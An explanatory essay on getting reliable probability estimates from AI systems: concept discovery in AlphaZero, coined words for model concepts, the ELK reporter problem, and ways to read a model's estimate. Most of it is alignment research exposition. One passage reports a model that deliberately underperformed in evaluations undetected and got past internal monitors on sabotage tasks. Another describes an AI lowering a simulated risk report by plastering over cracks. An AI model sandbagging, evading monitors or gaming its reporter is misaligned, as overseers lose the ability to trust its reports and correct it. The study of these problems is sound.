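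AlphaZero trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside the trained network. Much of the human chess vocabulary therefore has a counterpart in AlphaZero.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human chess players may not have. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero compares many possible lines of play and prefers one. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher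 at every step of the preferred line than at the matching steps of the rejected lines. They favoured directions that involved as few of the network's units as possible, and treated each one they found as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching. Some matched ideas people already had, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move less than 20% of the time in positions that exemplified each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining concept better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Less than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

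Four grandmasters, who had all held a world championship title, then tried to learn a few of the surviving concepts. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

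| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's score after teaching is slightly uncertain. The preprint of the same study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives it as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

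In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose the natural move, which places a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from further up the board, which tempts the opponent to push a pawn, and only then retreats to the natural square. The pawn move leaves the opponent's king a little more exposed, which lets AlphaZero give up its queen several moves later for long-term pressure. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" on seeing it. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four.

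Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if players gained and lost whole puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts. The average would still be above zero, but with much less certainty.

A harder problem is that the grandmasters may have learned something more general from seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. As a control, they also trained the student network on random positions, but they had no control for the grandmasters. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to the 2023 preprint, grandmasters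 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles and then chose a more familiar one.

It seems that people can learn some concepts that only a machine had, at least when the people are among the best in the world and the researchers have selected the concepts for being teachable. We learn little from this about the candidate concepts that the researchers filtered out. Schut and colleagues were also unable to put the concepts into words. They describe one of them, roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that this oversimplifies it. Teaching by example worked because AlphaZero's choice of move was a reliable standard for checking people's answers. To teach people a new category of danger in the same way, someone would need to collect situations in which the AI detects that danger and establish that the danger was real.

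### New words for model concepts

If a concept has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should do this routinely. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept, but point out that it would be hard to talk about houses if we had to describe a house each time. A new word also makes people less likely to assume that a machine concept matches a human one. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Using a name such as "sentiment-M" would remind everyone that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

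The method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers. Each training example is a prompt containing the word, paired with a preferred and a rejected response. The word comes to mean whatever makes the model favour the preferred responses. If a user leaves the word out of a prompt, the model behaves as before.

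Most of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments teach the model a human concept, such as the length or variety of its answers, but one tries to capture the model's own concept of a good answer. They sampled several answers to each instruction from Gemma, a Google language model, had Gemma score them, and trained a new word, "good-M", on the best and worst of each set. When they asked for extremely "good-M" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good-M" answers. One "not good-M" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes.

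The answers Gemma scored lowest were often refusals, so the new word did reveal something about how Gemma scores answers. But the gap in scores is modest, and anyone could have noticed the refusals by sorting the original answers by score. A trained word also lets people use the model's concept before they understand it, which makes it hard for them to judge a risk. Someone could ask a question using such a word and get the answer "4%" without knowing what had a 4% chance of happening.

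The obvious next step is to ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then had the model define them. The model described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such definitions by putting them into a prompt and measuring whether they had the intended effect on the model's behaviour. This test is sensible because a model can easily produce a definition that sounds right but has nothing to do with how it uses the word.

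Some of the definitions in the same study contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. A definition that relied on them could pass the test and still mislead a human reader. Anyone basing a risk estimate on a new word would therefore also have to check that people who had read the definition could pick out the same cases as the model.

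### Tiny machines

Teaching and new words won't cover every concept that a capable AI might use, so it matters how much people lose by having no word for a hazard. Suppose an AI's plan involves building machines far too small for people to notice or have any concept of. The map c discards these machines, so a translated account of the next few weeks shows people going about their lives, apparently in charge of their own affairs. But the machines could overpower everyone, and computers built from them are already steering events. Someone who asks "Are we in control?" may get the answer "yes", because c has discarded everything that would make the answer "no".

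A common reply is that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. Suppose machines slightly change how human brains work, so that people make more paperclips. People can understand the increase in paperclips even if they cannot understand the mechanism. If the AI arranged the change, or understands enough to prevent it, then it represents the fact that these seemingly random brain events tend to increase paperclip production. It can report that pattern to people who don't know how the machines work.

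The AI might forecast only a few weeks ahead, while people would need decades to discover that they were unhappy with the result. Defenders of the reply say that an AI that causes such trouble on purpose, or can prevent it, must be reasoning about the long term at least abstractly, and that people can ask about its conclusions. If the computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either have some idea why they will choose actions with a certain long-term effect or be simulating what they do, and either way there is something to translate.

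This argument requires an AI about as capable as whatever is causing the harm. It also covers only harm that some system has planned or foreseen. If the tiny machines have a side effect that no system has predicted, there is no knowledge of it to elicit.

Someone who wants a probability does better to ask about consequences and give dates. "Will more people than usual be seriously ill in June?" and "Could the operators still switch off the power station on 1 January?" are more useful questions than "Is anything strange going on?" The estimate includes causes that nobody could name, as it did with the bacteria that made Alice sick. If 0.02 of the dam's 0.06 probability of hidden weakness came from a chemical process unknown to engineers, the probability of a weak wall would still be 0.07. The owner would know the size of the risk without knowing how to stop the process.

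### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues build the same idea into the aim of their research. They use the term "narrow elicitation" for getting clear answers to questions that people can already ask, while leaving aside borderline cases and new concepts. They think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

As with the strawberry, the main aim is to learn why things look normal. A video of contented people may show actors, or automata built to look like people, in which case somebody had to work hard to make it look ordinary. "It happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer, as long as the reporter does not claim that the ordinary explanation is true.

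The boundary depends on what people already believe about causes. When Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he replies "7", people expect no explanation beyond randomness. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7, Christiano and colleagues would still accept "it was random" as an answer. When Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people assume he once learned it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer, then "because he learned it in school" is plainly false, and the reporter should not give that answer.

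A human concept can be useful even when the theory behind it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because these people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, it should answer that there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness is the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here and would not reject a method over this case. Still, it suggests that a concept can have a workable counterpart when it picks out a real cause by its typical effects. The probability of "miasma at next week's party" would then be a usable estimate of the chance of an outbreak.

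### Long delays and manipulated judgement

Asking what will have happened by a specific date misses harms that take longer to appear. A person reading a forecast of their life tomorrow can tell whether they will have eaten or been shot, but not whether a conversation that day will have set them on a path they would regret in ten years.

Christiano and colleagues propose to evaluate distant outcomes through a chain of delegation. The person judges only the next 24 hours and chooses which possible version of tomorrow's self they would most trust to take over the judging. That future self chooses the next one in the same way, until the chain reaches people who understand enough to evaluate the far future. The AI would need to predict these people's opinions only roughly, recognising, for example, that future people will be unhappy if they have lost all influence over events.

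The proposal's designers concede that small mistakes at each link in the chain could add up. They regard this as the same risk that people already run when they decide from day to day what sort of person to become. The comparison is reasonable as a defence of the goal, but it does not make the resulting probabilities easier to check. Nobody alive can verify the event "the people at the end of the chain will regard this as a disaster", and its probability rests on a long series of predictions about what imagined people would choose.

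Manipulation causes more trouble because it corrupts the judgement that was supposed to reveal the harm. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. If the AI predicts how the viewer will judge this outcome, it will predict delight. Nothing in the intervening years looks wrong to a human observer, and narrow elicitation would not flag the advertisement.

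The suggested remedy assumes that such manipulation is rare unless somebody is aiming for it. Beforehand, the viewer might have seen any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those possible futures, the viewer thinks a life spent on paperclips is bad. The AI can therefore average over futures that looked equally good in advance and discount a verdict that appears in only one of them, without anyone having to understand how the advertisement works.

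But the average is sometimes the wrong standard. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from the usual one. People would then go mad in almost all possible atmospheres, so averaging across them would favour the conclusions of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions similar to those people are adapted to. That requires a further judgement about which similarities matter.

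The remedy also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if other agents had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues recognise that a solution to ELK may not provide this. They call the approach their best guess and say it needs much more work. Until somebody does that work, an estimate built from questions about physical consequences with specified dates is best read as a lower bound on the probability of serious harm, because it leaves out harms that people would notice too late or would have been persuaded to welcome.

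## Choosing which output to read as the model's estimate

An owner who has settled on a precise event, such as "the wall is weak on 31 December", still has to get a probability for it, such as 0.07, from the AI. A trained network doesn't come with a list of states and probabilities that the owner could add up. If the AI is a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), the owner can look up the probability the model gives to an answer token, count how often the wall is weak in scenarios the model writes, ask the model for a percentage, train a small classifier on the network's internal activity, or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. These methods can give very different numbers for the same dam, even if the model has no faults.

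### The probability of a sentence

Developers first train a language model to continue text that people wrote. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that treating the probability of the words "the dam is unsafe" as the probability that the dam is unsafe confuses what people would write with what happens in the world.

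Suppose the model is continuing an inspector's note that begins "On 31 December the dam was". It first picks the dam's condition according to the probabilities in the dam example, treating the two weakened conditions as one, and then picks words for that condition the way inspectors do.

| Condition | Probability | Wording | How often inspectors use it for this condition | Probability of the sentence |
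|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | "sound" | 80% | 0.72 |
| Sound | 0.90 | "safe" | 20% | 0.18 |
| Weak wall | 0.07 | "weak" | 60% | 0.042 |
| Weak wall | 0.07 | "unsafe" | 40% | 0.028 |
| Silted | 0.03 | "silted up" | 100% | 0.03 |

A weak wall has a probability of 0.07, but the sentence with "unsafe" has only 0.028, because inspectors also use another word for a weak wall. Comparing "unsafe" with "safe" alone gives 0.028/(0.028 + 0.18), or about 13%, which is too high because inspectors usually call a good dam "sound". To get 0.07, someone has to add up the probabilities of every wording that describes a weak wall. If the owner had asked about "unsafe" dams instead, that person would also have to decide whether "silted up" counts, which is the old question about the map c. Some wordings are hard to place. Wagner and Abend ask, for example, where "probably heads" belongs in a list of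 possible coin tosses.

People also write more about some outcomes than others. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Suppose inspectors write a note about every weak or silted dam but only about one sound dam in ten. Out of 1,000 dams like this one, they would write about 90 sound dams, 70 weak ones and 30 silted ones. A model that learned perfectly from these notes would give the wordings that describe a weak wall a total probability of 70/190, or 37%.

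Developers usually then train the model further to give good answers, which can push the number the other way. Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no" to "Will the wall be weak?" and is rewarded only for correct answers. The best policy is to always answer "no", which is right 93% of the time. A model that answered "yes" at random 7% of the time would be right only 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of the time. Training therefore drives the probability of "yes" towards zero, although the model's own estimate is still 0.07. Wagner and Abend think that much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is this effect and shouldn't count as a failure of calibration.

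They conclude that we can expect answer probabilities to match the world only if the model's estimate is correct and the model gives each answer with the same probability that it estimates the answer has of being true. An owner who wants only the model's own estimate doesn't need that estimate to be correct. But training for accuracy doesn't reward a model for matching its answer probabilities to its estimates.

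### Counting sampled scenarios

The owner could have the model write 1,000 accounts of the dam's coming year and count those that end with a weak wall. This reduces the problem of wording, because a reader can recognise a weak wall however the account describes it. If the accounts follow the model's own probabilities, the share will be about 7%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more accounts. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 accounts will include it.

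But sampling draws on the same token probabilities, and Wagner and Abend treat it as a way to approximate them when a company doesn't disclose them. If the model writes about dams the way inspectors do, the count will be near 37%. The count also depends on sampling settings such as the "temperature", which users often lower to make a model choose its more likely tokens even more often. At a temperature of 0.8, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.07 in a single yes-or-no choice will answer "yes" only 3.8% of the time.

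Another difficulty is that an account describing only what inspectors would see will mention visible cracks but leave out hidden weakness. The owner would have to ask the model for the wall's actual condition at the end of each account, and the count would then depend on the model's answers.

### Asking for a percentage

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for a probability, which they call second-order prediction. The accurate answer is then "7%", so rounding the estimate down to zero no longer makes the answer more accurate.

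Developers can train a model to state its own probability estimates by using the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability x by (1 − x)² if the event happens and by x² if it doesn't. For a forecaster whose estimate is q, the expected penalty is (x − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when x = q. With q = 0.07, the expected penalty is 0.0651 for an answer of 7%, 0.07 for 0% and 0.25 for 50%. The small difference between the first two suggests that a model would need many training examples to learn to distinguish low risks from no risk.

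Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that paying people by the Brier score encourages them to give honest probabilities if they want the money, but a language model can't be paid. Training can replace payment because it adjusts the network directly, but computing the score requires knowing what happened. If the owner scores answers about hidden weakness against the inspectors' conclusions, training rewards a human simulator, which predicts what the inspectors would conclude instead of reporting its own estimate.

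Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They blame the models' knowledge and reasoning, which further training could improve, rather than the form of the question. That is a good reason for developers to train models to state probabilities, but it gives the owner little reason to trust a percentage from a model that nobody has trained or tested on questions of this kind.

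### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. To build one for the dam, engineers would record the activations while the model reads about dams whose walls they have tested, then train the classifier to separate weak walls from sound ones.

The probability that the probe outputs depends on how many of the dams in the engineers' collection were weak. If half were weak and the activations for the owner's dam show nothing distinctive, the probe will return about 50%. If 7% had been weak, it would return about 7% for the same activations, even though the model's own estimate would be unchanged. The probe gives the model's estimate only if the network encodes that estimate somewhere as a quantity and the probe has learned to read it.

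In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that the wall is weak. Finding with a probe that the concepts "wall" and "weak" are active doesn't show whether the network represents the wall as weak or as not weak. It also doesn't show whether the network is estimating the wall's condition or only supposing that the wall is weak in order to work out what would follow.

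Chalmers wants a "thought log" that lists an AI system's attitudes over time, such as a credence of 0.8 that a certain chess move will win. He thinks that existing methods make some progress towards this but that none is both broad and reliable, and he sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief-like states to probabilities. He avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat can represent a temperature and have a goal.

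### When an internal state counts as a credence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and meeting only one is not enough.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too. This excludes most forecasts, because nobody can check them yet. Accuracy alone is also not enough, since a probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what most people online accept. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had reached high accuracy on plain statements. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the researchers added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly".

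Coherence requires the readings to obey the rules of probability and to stay the same when someone rewords the question. If the reading for "the wall is weak" is 0.07, the reading for "the wall is not weak" should be 0.93. The owner can check this without knowing the wall's condition. Such tests help in judging an estimate, but they don't establish that a reading is the model's estimate, because many other properties of a sentence are also roughly coherent, including whether most Westerners believe it.

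Uniformity requires one method of reading a model's estimates to work across subjects. An owner relies on uniformity when using a probe trained on tested dams to read the model's estimate for a hazard nobody has tested. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, from a study in which the internal direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

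Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Researchers can check this by altering the state. If they push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Similarly, if they lower a supposed credence that the wall is weak, the model should become less likely to recommend repairs.

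A state that met all four conditions on questions people can settle would be a good candidate for the model's estimate on questions they can't. Extending the reading to those questions depends mainly on uniformity, the condition with the weakest evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no such state, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) allow in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that AI systems may lack interpretable beliefs.

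### Estimates that form only when someone asks

The model may not contain an estimate until the owner asks for one. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from dispositions stored in its weights. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for any claim Q, so it would have infinitely many dispositional beliefs, and no network could store a separate number for each.

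The definition of the model's own estimate still holds, because the sum over the AI's states exists whether or not the network has added it up, just as a page has a number of words before anyone counts them. The problem is harder if the network also has no settled probabilities for the states and constructs a new set for each wording of the question. Any reference to "the model's estimate" would then have to specify the wording that produced it.

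*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that language models automatically compute a confidence in their answer while answering, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked. Experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggest that this confidence is mostly separate from the token probabilities that produced the answer. When the researchers intervened at the position from which the model generates its answer, they found that the stated confidence did not depend on that position. A representation that did affect stated confidence appeared only after the answer. But a model could store a confidence in its answer without ever having computed the probability that a wall is weak.

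Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they computed the internal direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then split the model's representation of various concepts into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation but largely controlled what the model could report. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the first part put the new choice among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with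 5% for swapping the remainder.

In another experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. It must therefore have tracked their length, but no number appeared among the reportable representations. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46. They then replaced every reportable count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the answer changed to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

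This is partly encouraging for the owner, because asking a question can enable the model to report information it had used silently. It also shows that a stated number can change while the quantity that guides the model's behaviour stays the same. A model might allow for hidden weakness when it forecasts gauge readings but not in the percentage it states. People also have ordinary words for line lengths, and the method finds only concepts that match a single token, so it is unclear whether asking would also bring out a hazard that the model represents in its own categories.

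### How far the readings agree

If stated percentages, samples and probes all measured the same estimate, they should at least rank questions in a similar order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), using factual questions and mathematics problems on five versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. They published their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Probes and the consistency of sampled answers agreed moderately in most cases, partly because the researchers had trained the probes to predict that consistency.

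Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the minimum of 0.60 they had set. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Most of the numerical answers were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 27% of those same questions. Wagner and Abend's argument can explain why token probabilities differ from stated ones, but not why several ways of stating the same confidence disagree.

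Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals with the truth on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies, and resolution measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had the best calibration because, after the researchers converted the verbal labels to probabilities and adjusted them, it stayed close to the overall success rate. A forecaster who gave 28% for every question would have almost perfect calibration, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.202. Such forecasts would not help the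 owner of a hundred dams decide which one to repair.

The table doesn't show how the probes compare with a simple classifier that uses only the words in the question. In half of the 24 combinations of model and question set with valid probes, that classifier did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared. Some of what looks like the network's uncertainty may therefore be the probe detecting vocabulary typical of hard questions.

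In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25–60 percentage points above token probability and 60–78 points above accuracy on the same questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure as partial readings of a richer internal state. Its probes accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the calibrated measure, using largely different information for each.

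Results conflict on which of these signals is best. Among the studies that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews, one found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another found token probabilities preferable for less common questions, and a third found agreement among samples preferable to stated confidence. The paper's own experiments show that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are identical.

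These experiments mostly concern confidence in answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and the Qwen models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest current systems. Until someone shows that they don't carry over, it seems best to ask for a percentage on a precisely worded event, repeat the question in other words and formats, and compare the results with a count of sampled scenarios. If the percentages range from 2% to 30%, the owner should report that range rather than choose one figure as the model's estimate.

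### Written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. For a risk estimate, these steps can show which event the number refers to. If the model writes that it got 7% by adding the probabilities of hidden weakness and visible cracks, the owner can see that it left out silt, which the final figure alone would not show.

A figure in a model's written reasoning is the model's own estimate only if the reasoning reflects the computation that led to the answer and leaves out no important step. Chalmers doubts that either condition holds reliably. He cites experiments in which models gave false accounts of why they had reached their answers, and he expects written reasoning to omit many of the attitudes that matter. If a system doesn't use written steps to reach its answers, an explanation requested afterwards may have little to do with how it reached them.

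The newest models' reasoning may also be less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

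OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be limited mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. None of these tests measured whether the probabilities in the written reasoning matched the model's own estimates, but the findings do make it riskier to infer anything from what the reasoning leaves out. If the written steps never mention silt, the owner should ask about it directly.

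## Training a reporter that translates instead of imitating people

Developers can train a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers in human terms, instead of relying on the answers the model already gives. Training requires questions with known answers, such as whether the walls were weak in dams that engineers have since drained and drilled. But the owner wants an answer about a dam that nobody has drilled. A human simulator, which is a reporter that imitates human answers, can be right about every drilled dam and still leave out most of what the predictor has inferred about this one.

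### How each reporter reaches an answer

Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters in the simple case where the AI and the person each reason with a Bayes net. The SmartVault's predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and the planned actions, computes a joint probability distribution over its other variables, and uses that distribution to predict the second part of the video. A person who labels the training data sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers a joint distribution over their own variables, and answers each question using the variables relevant to it.

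The direct translator has a function for each human variable that computes it from some of the predictor's variables. It applies these functions to the distribution the predictor has already inferred, then uses the result to answer. The human simulator copies only the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part into the person's Bayes net, then runs the person's own inference on them. Nothing else the predictor has inferred affects its answer.

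In the notation for world models, O′(s′) is what an observer would see if the AI's state s′ were the actual one. The human simulator replaces the translation map c with an indirect map that runs through these observations:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The map c sends each AI state s′ to one human state. The indirect map c* sends s′ to a probability distribution over human states, which describes what a person would believe after seeing the observations that s′ produces. If a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room, c sends the AI's state to "hacked camera", while c* sends it mostly to "cat in the room". c* sends any two AI states that produce the same observations to the same distribution.

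Suppose people who look at the dam at the end of the year give "unsafe" a probability of 0.01 if the gauges look normal and 0.95 if they see cracks. Each reporter then gives the four conditions these weights.

| Condition at year's end | Model's probability | Direct translator's weight for "unsafe" | Human simulator's weight for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weakened inside, gauges normal | 0.06 | 1 | 0.01 |
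| Weakened, with visible cracks | 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Silted, gauges normal | 0.03 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| Reported probability | | 0.07 or 0.10 | 0.019 |

The gauges look normal in three of the conditions, which have a total probability of 0.99, so the human simulator reports 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.019. This is the average of what people would believe, weighted by the AI's forecast of what they will see.

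The simulator's figure also does not change with the evidence that matters most. If a new survey raised the AI's probability of hidden weakness from 0.06 to 0.36 and lowered its probability of a sound wall to 0.60, the direct translator would report 0.37 or 0.40. The human simulator would still report 0.019, because the forecast for the gauges and cracks would not have changed.

An AI that chose plans by their reported risk could exploit this. Rebuilding the wall or just plastering over any cracks would lower the simulator's figure to 0.01. Plaster alone would not lower the direct translator's figure.

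### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test each training strategy by looking for a counterexample, a possible situation in which training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes and whatever it learns. A counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

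The obvious strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. For the SmartVault, developers would let a weak AI operate the building, so that any tampering would be visible on video. The translator and the human simulator would then both answer every training question correctly, so the data wouldn't favour translation. If the people labelling the videos make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

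Developers could get harder examples by having a trusted person operate the building and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody touched the camera. If the operator labels the data, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. But a reporter could reason within the human model more thoroughly than any actual person and check all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that relied on facts about transistors that no person knew.

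AI assistants might teach people those facts. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that researchers find a safe way to train such assistants. The remaining problem is the amount of computation required, because gradient descent may acquire knowledge with much less computation than an AI would need to explain it to people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the computation needed for the predictor. With so little extra computation, people might still learn less than the predictor has, and a reporter could imitate these better-informed people.

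People could also skip the explanations and search directly for the change to their own model that most improves its predictions, an idea called imitative generalisation. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond". People could then predict the video very well and still have no way to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code that runs our universe from aliens who simulate it. The right correspondence between the code and everyday objects might seem obviously correct once people had found it, perhaps after only a few years of study. However, a training method needs a way to recognise the right correspondence for any model, and people's sense that a correspondence is obvious doesn't provide one.

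### Penalties on the reporter

If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, developers can add a penalty for some feature of the reporter's structure. Training then minimises the sum of the reporter's errors and the penalty, so it selects the reporter with the lower penalty.

Developers could, for instance, penalise complex reporters. A direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator because it only needs a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs the person's whole model, including how every concept relates to the others.

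But the simulator's complexity depends only on the person's model, while the translator's grows with the gap between the two ontologies. Suppose people's entire model of dams consists of two numbers, 0.01 for normal gauges and 0.95 for cracks. If the predictor distinguishes four conditions, the translator needs a table with four entries, which is about as simple. If the predictor instead tracks the strength of a million small blocks of concrete and the water pressure in each, the translator needs a rule for which combinations amount to a weak wall. The simulator still needs only the two numbers and the forecast of what people will see.

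More generally, someone who had the AI's model and the map c could work out most of the person's model. So the map must contain roughly as much information as it takes to describe the person's model given the AI's, and it may contain far more. The main things it can leave out are people's mistakes and gaps in knowledge, which only the simulator has to include. A complexity penalty may therefore work while the AI's categories are close to ours but fail as they diverge. Asking only one narrow question doesn't remove the problem, because even the rule for "weak wall" can become arbitrarily complicated.

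A penalty on computation time looks better, because a translator can reuse the difficult inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to run inference through the person's model to answer even a single question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a translator may have to read a great many of them, which could take longer than the fixed time needed to imitate a person.

The human simulator would be slow if the training questions required very hard inferences. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the translator couldn't make these either, so they would give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some cleverly chosen set of questions would be hard for a simulator and easy for a translator. They considered this approach more hopeful than the strategies before it.

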